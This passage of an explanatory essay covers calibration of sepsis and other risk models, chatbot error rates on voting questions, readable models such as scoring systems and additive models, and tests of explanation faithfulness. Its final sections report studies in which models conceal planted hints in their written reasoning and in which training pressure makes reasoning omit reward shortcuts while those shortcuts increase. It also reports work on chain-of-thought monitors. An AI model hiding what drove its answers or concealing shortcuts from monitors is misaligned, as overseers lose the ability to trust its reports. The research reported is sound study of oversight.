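Platt scaling uses the same equation to correct forecasts, but here the slope, b, is used to measure whether the forecasts differ from one another by the right amount. A slope of 1 means they do. A slope below 1 means they are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. A slope above 1 means they are too close together. With a slope of 2.139, if one patient's forecast odds are twice another's, the real odds are about 2^2.139, or 4.4, times as high.

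| Model | AUROC | Calibration slope | Observed ÷ predicted events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.738 | 2.139 | 2.03 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.707 | 0.991 | 1.79 |
| XGBoost | 0.697 | 0.602 | 1.67 |
| AUB-HAS2, a simple clinical score | 0.690 | 0.557 | 1.46 |

Naive Bayes ranked patients by risk best, but none of its predicted risks exceeded 7.2%, although 10.1% of patients had an event. A hospital that offered extra monitoring to patients with a predicted risk of at least 10% would not have offered it to anyone.

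Naive Bayes usually has the opposite problem, because it tends to count the same evidence twice, which makes its forecasts too extreme. If the double counting squares every patient's odds, the calibration slope is 0.5. Erdoğan and colleagues had applied Platt scaling at the first hospital, where only 27 patients had events. This correction probably pushed the forecasts too close together.

The calibration slope measures only how far apart the forecasts are, so it can be near 1 even when every patient's log odds are off by the same amount. Gradient boosting predicted about 21 events, but 38 occurred. Patients at the second hospital were older and had far more emergency surgery, and their event rate was 10.1%, against 3.8% at the first. A small local sample would be enough to correct a uniform shift in the log odds.

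With only 38 events, the order of the models is uncertain. No machine learning model ranked patients significantly better than AUB-HAS2, which uses a few facts such as age, anaemia and whether the surgery is an emergency. XGBoost and gradient boosting are both boosted-tree methods, but their calibration slopes were 0.602 and 0.991 respectively, so the type of model is a poor guide to calibration in a new hospital.

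Researchers can measure a predictive model's error margins, but many have not done so. In *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, Mazza, Neri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 75 studies of models that predict how intensive-care patients with sepsis will fare. Of these, 38 reported calibration results, 27 reported external validation and only three tested a model on patients followed forward in time.

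### Chatbots on how to vote

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had researchers ask seven generative systems common voter questions: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of October's answers on voting logistics included an outdated or inaccurate statement of fact. The rate was about 33% for Claude, 25% for Copilot and 10% for ChatGPT.

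McQue's NPR story *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), summarised in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), includes the companies' replies. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said that some safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers ran part of the test through its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had compared answers from that interface with those from the website and found them comparable. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. OpenAI objected to an experiment that "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response". Its objection appears to concern a separate test, in which NPR pressed chatbots to recommend candidates, rather than the error rate.

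De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) found a similar order in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*. They tested six models in June and judged 89% of GPT-5.5's English answers to ordinary voter questions accurate and complete, compared with 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But they also reached both models through a developer interface, so their result does not settle Anthropic's objection. They asked each question only once per model, state and language, and they probably raised the error rates by choosing states where rules had changed or were in dispute.

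### What counts as an error

An error rate for sepsis alerts depends on definitions, including the unit of analysis and the time allowed for sepsis to develop. Once researchers have fixed these, a program can compute the rate from hospital records. But a chatbot can make many claims in one answer, omit an important one or refuse to answer, so someone has to judge each case. De la Fuente and colleagues wrote out what a complete answer to each question should contain, had a language model check the answers for faults, and then had seven analysts classify the answers.

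Other studies have drawn the line elsewhere. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Google's AI answers in January and February and found no verifiable factual errors, but many answers were incomplete. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test of four chatbots by Forum AI, which also assessed bias and the choice of sources. The table shows how much the definition changed the result within each study:

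| Study | One definition | Another definition |
|---|---|---|
| Gardner | Could mislead a voter: 5.9% | Outdated or inaccurate: 13.9% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, English answers | Outdated or inaccurate: 12% | Also counting incomplete answers: 29% |
| Bloomberg, on Forum AI | At least one factual error: nearly 36% | Also counting bias and poor sources: 90% |
| States United | Verifiable factual error: 0% | Incomplete list of candidates for governor, ChatGPT only: 88.9% |

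The share of answers that contain an error also depends on how long the answers are. If each answer contains ten facts, and each fact has an independent 1.5% chance of being wrong, about 14% of answers will contain an error. If users asked for the same facts one at a time, 1.5% of answers would be wrong.

Refusals make these error rates harder to interpret, as they do hallucination rates. In Gardner's data, 32% of voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, a technical error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. An error rate that excluded these cases would miss much of the difference between the two languages.

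None of these studies measured calibration. A voter who receives a wrong registration deadline usually gets no confidence score that could prompt them to check it. A sepsis score at least ranks patients by risk, even when it is inaccurate as a probability.

### When people act on a forecast

Unlike a weather forecast, a sepsis alert can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk of sepsis, and doctors treat them all early and prevent half of the cases. Only 20 patients develop sepsis, so the model seems to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two. If developers retrain it on these records, it will predict a 20% risk for such patients, which is correct only while doctors keep treating them early.

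Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose 20 of 100 alerted patients would meet the definition of sepsis even without the alerts. The alerts prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for five more, whose organs are failing for another reason. These five now also meet the definition, so the share of correct alerts rises from 20% to 25% although the forecasts are no better.

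Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this second effect may have inflated version 2's accuracy. They consider a large effect less likely because sepsis rates stayed close to historical levels and the hospitals had already used version 1's alerts. The steady rates are only partly reassuring, since prevention lowers the recorded rate and extra orders raise it, and the two could cancel out. The comparison between versions may also favour version 2, because only its scores triggered alerts during the study. Tuttle and colleagues avoided feedback from version 2's alerts by testing it while doctors could not see its scores. They found an AUROC of 0.86 per stay, which was within Wong and colleagues' range, so feedback is unlikely to explain most of version 2's ability to rank patients.

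Chatbots are also subject to feedback. NPR reported that campaigns and influence operations now write web pages for chatbots to repeat, which changes the material the chatbots draw on. Developers also change the systems while researchers are testing them. Partway through the States United study, Google began replacing its written answers to election questions with lists of links.

### What observation cannot isolate

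The chatbots gave wrong answers 14% of the time, while 74% to 87% of the patients flagged by the Epic alarm did not have sepsis. These figures do not show that the chatbots are more reliable, because hospitals accept many false alarms to catch a rare and dangerous condition. Hospitals could reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but they would miss more cases. The two systems also differ in their task, data and users, so the comparison cannot show what difference generating text makes.

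Version 2 of the Epic model replaced logistic regression with boosted trees, but it also added local tuning and changes meant to fix earlier problems in the method, so its better results are not evidence that boosted trees are more reliable. The differences in results between hospitals are just as hard to attribute to one cause. Sepsis that begins in hospital is harder to predict than sepsis present on arrival, and 72% of cases at Emory began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. But the hospitals also differed in how ill their patients were and how quickly staff ran blood counts.

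Wong and colleagues did not test whether the alerts saved lives. Hospitals could test this by showing alerts for a random half of patients and comparing deaths, but they may be reluctant to withhold alerts they already rely on. Wong and colleagues could not even run both versions silently for a while, because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

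## Models simple enough to read

Epic's first sepsis alarm was a logistic regression, a kind of model that people can often read, but it was proprietary. Other predictive models are public and small enough for a person to work through by hand, mainly scoring systems, short decision trees and generalized additive models.

### Points, rules and curves

A scoring system adds up a few whole-number points. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives one that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of release from custody. A person gets one point for at least two earlier arrests, another for a longer arrest record, one for an earlier arrest under a local ordinance, and one for being 18 to 24 at release. Anyone aged 40 or over loses a point. The total corresponds to a risk:

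| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old with two earlier arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2, which gives a predicted arrest risk of 73.1%. A 45-year-old with the same record scores 0, which gives 26.9%. Each additional point multiplies the predicted odds of arrest by about 2.7.

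An algorithm called RiskSLIM chose the inputs and the points. It searches for whole numbers between −10 and 10 that minimize

average log loss + λ × number of inputs with non-zero points

With λ set to 0.01, the algorithm adds another input only if doing so lowers the average log loss by at least 0.01. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so training favours calibrated predicted risks as far as whole-number points allow.

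A rule list is the simplest kind of decision tree, in which a "yes" to any question ends the process. An algorithm called CORELS produced this list for predicting arrest within two years, using data from Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict arrest.
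4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A 30-year-old with two earlier offences reaches rule 4. Readers can also object to rule 1, which predicts arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, even one with no record.

A generalized additive model replaces points with curves:

log odds = baseline + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Each f can be drawn as a graph of one input. A reader can find a patient's age on the horizontal axis and read its contribution off the vertical axis. Logistic regression is the special case in which every graph is a straight line. Some additive models also include heat maps for pairs of inputs whose effects depend on each other.

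Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, fitted an additive model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11% of whom died. Take an 86-year-old with a temperature above 41.5°C and very low diastolic blood pressure. With a baseline risk of 10%, and assuming that fever and blood pressure each contribute one full point and everything else contributes zero, the prediction is:

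| Term | Contribution | Total log odds | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 | −2.20 | 10% |
| Age 86 | +0.35 | −1.85 | 14% |
| Temperature above 41.5°C | +1.00 | −0.85 | 30% |
| Very low diastolic blood pressure | +1.00 | +0.15 | 54% |

Fever and blood pressure contribute equally in log odds, but when fever is added first, it seems to raise the risk by 16 percentage points and blood pressure by 24. Adding blood pressure first would swap these figures, so log odds are a better scale for comparing contributions.

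### The asthma patients

The pneumonia records came from a project in the mid-1990s that aimed to predict which patients doctors could safely treat at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, and on one dataset a neural network had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate program that learned readable rules found that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

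The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds in *Transparent ML* that people with asthma often seek care sooner. If doctors had used the predictions to decide whom to send home, they could have denied these patients the care that had kept their risk low.

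Tests on held-out patients would not have exposed the problem, because those patients had received the same care. Giving asthma patients a low risk would have made a model better calibrated for them. The model correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, but doctors needed to know who would survive at home.

The project's researchers chose logistic regression for use on patients. Like the neural network, it had learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could see the weight for asthma and change it. They also knew ways to correct the neural network for asthma, but they didn't know what other dangerous patterns it might contain.

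The additive model later found the asthma pattern again, and it found two the project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower risk. In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for a talk, the researchers say they believe the original neural network had learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease. The graph for heart rate revealed a quirk in the records, where zero apparently stood for "normal". The recorded rate was zero for 91% of patients, and nobody had a rate between 40 and 120.

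An expert can repair the model by setting the asthma graph to zero. Deleting the asthma column and retraining would be riskier, because the graphs of correlated inputs, such as wheezing, could change to reproduce the same pattern. The repaired model will overestimate deaths among asthma patients in the original records, but this is deliberate.

In this case, making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy. The additive model with heat maps had an AUROC of 0.857, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.843 for logistic regression.

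### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use readable models rather than large models with explanations added afterwards. She says that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the inputs are meaningful, and she calls it a myth that accuracy always requires complexity. The three-rule list, for example, had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use and that needs more than 130 pieces of information.

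She also gives a reason to expect accurate simple models to exist. Many different models usually fit a limited amount of data almost equally well. The larger this set of models, which she calls the Rashomon set, the more likely it is to include a simple one. This makes an accurate simple model plausible but does not guarantee one for any particular problem.

Readable models also have practical advantages. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to take it into account themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know this. Longer forms also lead to more typing errors. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of being wrong, 73% of forms contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

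Finally, Rudin argues that comparing models on fixed data underrates readable ones. When she helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on the same data. But understanding the models helped her team find and correct problems in the data, which improved the predictions significantly.

Rudin proposes banning black-box models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker rule would require companies to report how well readable models perform on the same task. Some companies would only have to publish the model they already have. Rudin believes COMPAS, for example, would be readable if it were not secret.

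### Where readable models mislead

Rudin's argument is strongest for tables with meaningful columns. She accepts that a short list of pixels would explain nothing about a picture. A word can also mean different things in different sentences. For images, she suggests networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training examples. Such a network might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. The prediction is a weighted sum of these similarities. These networks have been about as accurate as the networks they were derived from. But a deep network still computes the similarities, so a reader can follow the sum without knowing why the network rated two heads as similar.

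Correlated inputs can make the weights of even a simple linear model misleading. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) fitted a linear model of apartment prices that gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms. The model also included the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, which are correlated with the total, so the negative weight does not mean that extra rooms make apartments cheaper.

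In the extreme case, two inputs A and B are always equal. The formulas 3A, 3B and 5A − 2B then give identical predictions, but a reader could conclude from the first that only A matters, from the second that only B matters, and from the third that B lowers the outcome. Each formula describes its own model correctly, but none is evidence of how A or B affects the outcome in the world. Caruana and colleagues likewise warn against interpreting their graphs causally.

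Rudin uses the existence of many accurate models to support her argument, but it also means that the reasons a defendant gets for a prediction could depend on which of two equally accurate models was used. Rudin sees the choice as an advantage, because experts can pick a model that makes sense to them. But experts who picked a pneumonia model because it seemed plausible might have rejected the one with the asthma pattern and never learned what was wrong with the data.

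Curves can also be too irregular to interpret. In the pneumonia model, risk jumps at ages 67 and 86 and falls after 100. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump and that the fall is probably an artefact of the few patients that old. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that people cannot meaningfully check such detailed graphs against what they know, and proposes models made only of simple, smooth hills and valleys.

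### The cost in accuracy

Older comparisons mostly support Rudin. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* found no strict trade-off in 68,500 model runs on 20 datasets.

Recent results are less favourable. TabArena, which Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) introduced in *TabArena*, compares methods on 51 datasets and gives each an Elo rating, as in chess. A lead of 400 points means that a method should win ten comparisons for every one it loses. Its additive model is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which builds its graphs from many small decision trees. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, give the ratings as of October 2026, from which one can calculate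 how often the EBM should win:

| Method | Type | Elo | Expected EBM wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Tabular foundation model | 1,957 | 2% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Tabular foundation model | 1,859 | 3% |
| RealMLP | Neural network | 1,476 | 22% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,411 | 29% |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1,400 | 30% |
| EBM | Additive model | 1,254 | – |
| Linear model | Weighted sum | 988 | 82% |

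The two foundation models used default settings. The other models' ratings are for weighted averages of several tuned versions. Much of the boosted trees' lead came from this tuning. With default settings, the EBM (1,192) rated about the same as LightGBM (1,184) and XGBoost (1,209), though well below CatBoost (1,361).

Elo counts wins, not their size, so a method could get a low rating by losing most comparisons by tiny margins. The ratings are also not evidence about calibration, because TabArena compares methods on two-class problems by AUROC, which doesn't measure it. But the foundation models' lead is large enough that Rudin's claim of little difference between algorithms no longer holds for tabular data in general, though it may still hold in some fields. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (2026) tested one such model, TabPFN, on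 twelve medical tasks and reached the conclusion in its title.

The cost also varies between datasets. Koike compared several readable models on predicting diabetes and the number of bicycle rentals:

| Model | Diabetes: AUROC | Bicycle rentals: root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 0.825 | 141.9 |
| EBM, single inputs only | 0.829 | 99.8 |
| Koike's model, 15 simple shapes | 0.824 | 66.0 |
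| EBM with pairs of inputs | 0.831 | 49.4 |

For diabetes, even the simplest model was almost as good as the best. For bicycles, adding pairs of inputs halved the EBM's error. One likely reason is that commuters ride at eight on a Monday but not on a Sunday, so the effect of the hour depends on the type of day. A model with only one curve for the hour cannot represent this.

Adding detail to a model can improve its accuracy, but it gives people more to read. On bicycle data, the method in *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) closed 62% of the accuracy gap with an average of 4.6 conditional interactions, and 85% with an average of 9.8. But models are sometimes larger than necessary. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) found that an algorithm that searches for the best small decision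 tree produced much smaller trees than the standard method, with slightly lower accuracy.

### Do people decide better with a readable model?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either eight inputs or just two, floor area and number of bathrooms. Some participants could see its weights, while others saw only its predictions. The two-input and eight-input versions made the same prediction for almost every apartment, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

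Participants who saw the two-input model with its weights were best at guessing its predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than participants who saw the eight-input model without its weights. On ordinary apartments, following the model more closely would have helped, because it was more accurate than the participants.

The researchers also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it predicted a price that was far too high. Participants who could see the weights corrected this error less than those who could not. A second experiment, with prices typical of the whole country, produced the same result.

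In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and seeing the weights no longer made a difference. The researchers suspected that the weights had distracted people from the odd layout, so in the fourth experiment they warned some participants that the apartment was unusual. Visible weights again made people worse at correcting the error if they got no warning, but made no difference if they did. Developers could add such warnings to real systems, but they would need a way to detect unusual inputs.

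The participants were laypeople working with one simple model, so doctors or judges might behave differently. Readability did help the researchers, who used the $350,000 weight to design apartments that would fool the model. Reading the model helped experts who were looking for its faults before anyone relied on it, as in the pneumonia case, but not people who had to judge one case after another.

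### Size and meaning

An ordinary set of boosted trees predicts well but is too complex for people to read. If it has 1,000 trees, each prediction is the sum of 1,000 numbers that depend on many combinations of inputs. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) can also contain thousands of trees, but each tree uses only one or two inputs. Software can therefore combine all the trees that use only age, for example, into a single graph, so people have only a few dozen graphs to read.

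An additive model can have too many terms to read. Caruana and colleagues built one with 4,456 terms to predict whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It ranked patients as well as boosted trees did, with an AUROC of 0.783. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, they displayed the six largest contributions, which add up to 1.49 in log-odds. But raising the risk from the average of 9% to 93% takes about 4.95, so 70% of the increase came from terms they did not display. Four of the six terms were counts of hospital stays over different periods, so a recent stay was included in all four.

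A small naive Bayes model, by contrast, is generative in the statistical sense and as easy to read as a scoring system. In the one-word spam filter, the share of spam contributes ln(0.40/0.60), or −0.41, and the word "invoice" contributes ln 4, or +1.39, which together give the earlier 73%. If the filter also included the word "attached", a reader would see another +1.39 and could spot the double counting. Readable models are not necessarily accurate, and naive Bayes was the weakest of the seven readable classifiers that Billa and colleagues tested. A filter with 50,000 words would work the same way but would be too long for anyone to read in full.

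## Tests of explanations for models too large to read

A neural network with millions of parameters is too large for a person to check by hand, as they could a scoring system by adding up its points, so its users rely on a separate explanation. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches what the model computed. A heat map that highlights a tumour can reassure a doctor even if the network based its diagnosis on something else in the scan. Most tests of faithfulness therefore change something, such as the network's parameters or a hint in the prompt, and check whether the explanation changes too.

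### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for one prediction. In the pneumonia example, fever seemed to raise the risk by 16 percentage points when it was counted before low blood pressure and by 24 when it was counted after. Shapley values, which come from game theory, remove this dependence on order by averaging over every possible order, so fever and low blood pressure get 20 points each.

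The shares need not be equal. Suppose a model predicts the risk of a heart attack from two inputs:

| Inputs the model knows | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Smoking | 20% |
| High blood pressure | 30% |
| Both | 60% |

Smoking adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 20. High blood pressure adds 20 or 40 points, so its value is 30. Together they account for the whole rise from 10% to 60%. With n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

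φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's prediction given only the inputs in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. Twenty inputs have more than a million subsets, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample.

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the software has to supply a value for it. In the earlier example, inputs A and B are always equal, so the formulas 3A and 5A − 2B always give the same prediction. Suppose A and B average 0 and are both 1 in the case being explained. If the software replaces a missing input with its average, the Shapley values of A and B are 3 and 0 for the first formula and 5 and −2 for the second. If it infers the missing input from the known one, they are 1.5 and 1.5 for both formulas.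 Using averages shows which formula the model uses, while inferring the missing input measures how much information each input carries. A user who does not know which method the software used can easily misread the result.

Methods for images involve a similar choice. Integrated gradients calculates each pixel's credit by multiplying its difference from a baseline image by the average effect of changing that pixel as the baseline is gradually turned into the real image. If the baseline is all black, a black pixel always gets zero credit, even if the network recognised a blackbird by its black feathers. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) warns that changing the baseline can make a relevant feature look irrelevant.

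Disagreement between explanation methods is therefore unsurprising. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six methods on four datasets and eight predictive models and found that they often disagreed. In its interviews, 84% of practitioners said they had encountered such disagreement in their daily work. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods often treated as interchangeable, but argues that most reported disagreements are between methods that calculate different quantities. A method that ranks features differently on repeated runs with the same settings gives better evidence of its own instability.

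### Randomizing the network

Even if all methods agreed, they could all be wrong. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a simple test for heat maps. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting nearest the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network's output should change. They ran the test on a large classifier of everyday photographs and on smaller networks that classify images of handwritten digits and clothing.

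| Method | What the map represents | Effect of random parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How much a small change in each pixel would change the score | Map changes |
| GradCAM | The gradient at the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarser map | Map changes |
| Integrated gradients | The gradient averaged from a baseline, times the pixel's difference from it | Map looks similar, but positive and negative areas get mixed up |
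| Guided backpropagation | The gradient, dropping negative values at each layer | Map barely changes |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM times guided backpropagation | Map barely changes |

The maps from guided backpropagation still showed a clear bird when the network could no longer recognise birds. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines without any training.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the training examples but could only guess on new ones. For a network trained this way on digits, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant. Integrated gradients also kept the digit's outline, because it multiplies gradients by pixel values, which are zero in the background whatever the network has learned.

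Passing this test is only a minimum requirement. A map of random noise generated from the parameters would change completely when the parameters changed, but it would explain nothing. Whether a method fails can also depend on the pictures. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that each contained more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Ordinary gradients and guided backpropagation both passed, highlighting the object that determined the label. A picture of a single bird cannot provide this evidence, because any method that traces the bird will seem to be right.

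Methods based on Shapley values can also pass. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the explanations from DeepLift SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, changed when the model's parameters were randomized. So did those from every other tested method that leaves the gradients unaltered.

### Planting a hint

A language model can also write out its reasoning before it answers. Many papers treat this text as an explanation, including 16 of the 42 medical AI papers surveyed in *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025). But a model rewarded for right answers gets the same reward whether or not the written reasoning describes how it reached them.

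Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested this by planting hints:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Have another language model judge whether the reasoning says that the hint affected the answer. Repeating the hint does not count.

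They compared three reasoning models, which developers had trained with rewards to reason at length, with seven ordinary assistants. The table shows how often the models acknowledged the hint:

| Hint | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside the answer | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
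| A long argument for the answer | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| An answer inserted as if the model had given it earlier | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

When the user simply asked "Are you sure?", almost no model acknowledged that the question had changed its answer.

DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary assistant with the same base model as DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged the professor 7% of the time, compared with R1's 59%. Later training can therefore change faithfulness greatly. Chua and Evans suggest that the reward matters, because R1's training mainly rewarded correct final answers, whereas developers of ordinary assistants often use a reward model that scores the whole response. When Chua and Evans asked GPT-4o to act as such a reward model, it strongly preferred responses that hid the hint's influence. This evidence is indirect because they did not have the developers' actual reward models.

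Models also changed 1% to 5% of their answers for reasons unrelated to the hint. If a model switches its answer on 20% of questions and would have made a tenth of those switches anyway, it would acknowledge the hint in only 90% of them even if it were entirely faithful. These unrelated switches cannot explain acknowledgement rates near zero.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a larger test with 12 open models. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did.

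The rates also depend on how the cases are classified. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little. It also matters which text people read. A keyword search found the hint mentioned in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. A mention is not always an admission that the hint mattered, but someone who sees only the final answer will miss most of the evidence.

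### Incomplete or unfaithful?

An explanation can leave out a cause without containing anything false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests do not distinguish incomplete explanations from false ones. They replaced reasoning that had failed the hint test with three dots. In many settings, this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, and for one model and hint in 60%. The reasoning in those cases had affected the answer, although it may not have described every influence correctly.

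They also sampled many explanations of each answer. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it was close to 90% for Google's Gemma 3 4B, but below 50% for the two other models. Sampling more made little difference when the hint was a black square or hidden in metadata. Even with Gemma, a user who read only one explanation might usually find no mention of the professor. If each explanation independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, at least one of 16 would do so 89% of the time.

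Hints such as "the answer is A" may also be too easy, because a model can use them without writing anything down. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested models with harder clues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It gave them mathematical problems they could not solve, with clues to the answers. One clue was an email exchange in which the model had to solve a brainteaser and then add 4.

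In 21,272 runs with clues that models could not use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which the text plausibly omitted both the main steps and any mention of the clue. This standard is looser than the hint test because it would accept reasoning that correctly worked through a clue but claimed that the numbers came from a dream. Under the stricter standard, which requires the model to mention the clue, models were not reliably faithful even with complex clues.

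For safety monitoring, the looser standard may be enough. METR had another language model read the reasoning and decide whether the model had used a clue. This monitor caught 99.3% of the runs with clues and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. As with sepsis alerts, the value of a flag depends on how common the behaviour is. If one run in 1,000 involved cheating, a monitor with these error rates would wrongly flag about 38 runs for each one it correctly flagged.

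Newer models show a similar contrast between easy and hard hints. *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, a LessWrong post, compared how often models followed a simple hint without mentioning it with how often they chose the same answer when given no hint. The difference was 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and 38 for GPT-5.5. Complex hints barely increased how often models chose the hinted answer. Another post, *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work*, quotes Anthropic's observation that Claude Opus 4 uses planted hints much less than earlier models did. When a model ignores hints, researchers have few cases to examine in which a hint changed its answer.

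Planted hints are also artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning without them. One sign is that a model argues for "yes" on two questions that cannot both have that answer, using a different kind of argument each time. Reasoning models did better on this test too, but were not entirely faithful.

Written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that base models with a lower loss are better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. It also found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can help a model control what it writes. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect but expects its models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning.

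### When training changes the explanation

Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative about shortcuts, which are ways to earn the reward without doing the task properly. Google estimated this effect from a small training run that put direct pressure on the written reasoning and was not part of any released model (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

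| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Terms related to shortcuts in the reasoning | 61% fewer |
| Features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts | 26% more |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought that the model was taking far fewer shortcuts. But if the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, in line with the features of the solutions, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there would be 126 at the end, 46 unmentioned. Mentioned shortcuts would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61% therefore seems to reflect mainly a change in vocabulary.

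In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The pressure on the reasoning is therefore the likely cause of the fall in mentions.

### Finding features inside a network

Researchers who study a network's internals do not have to trust what it writes. But a single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, so a list of active units explains little. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate these meanings. It converts the activity x of one layer into a longer list of features z, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the original activity as x̂. Its training loss is

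‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The squared term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the other term penalizes the use of many features.

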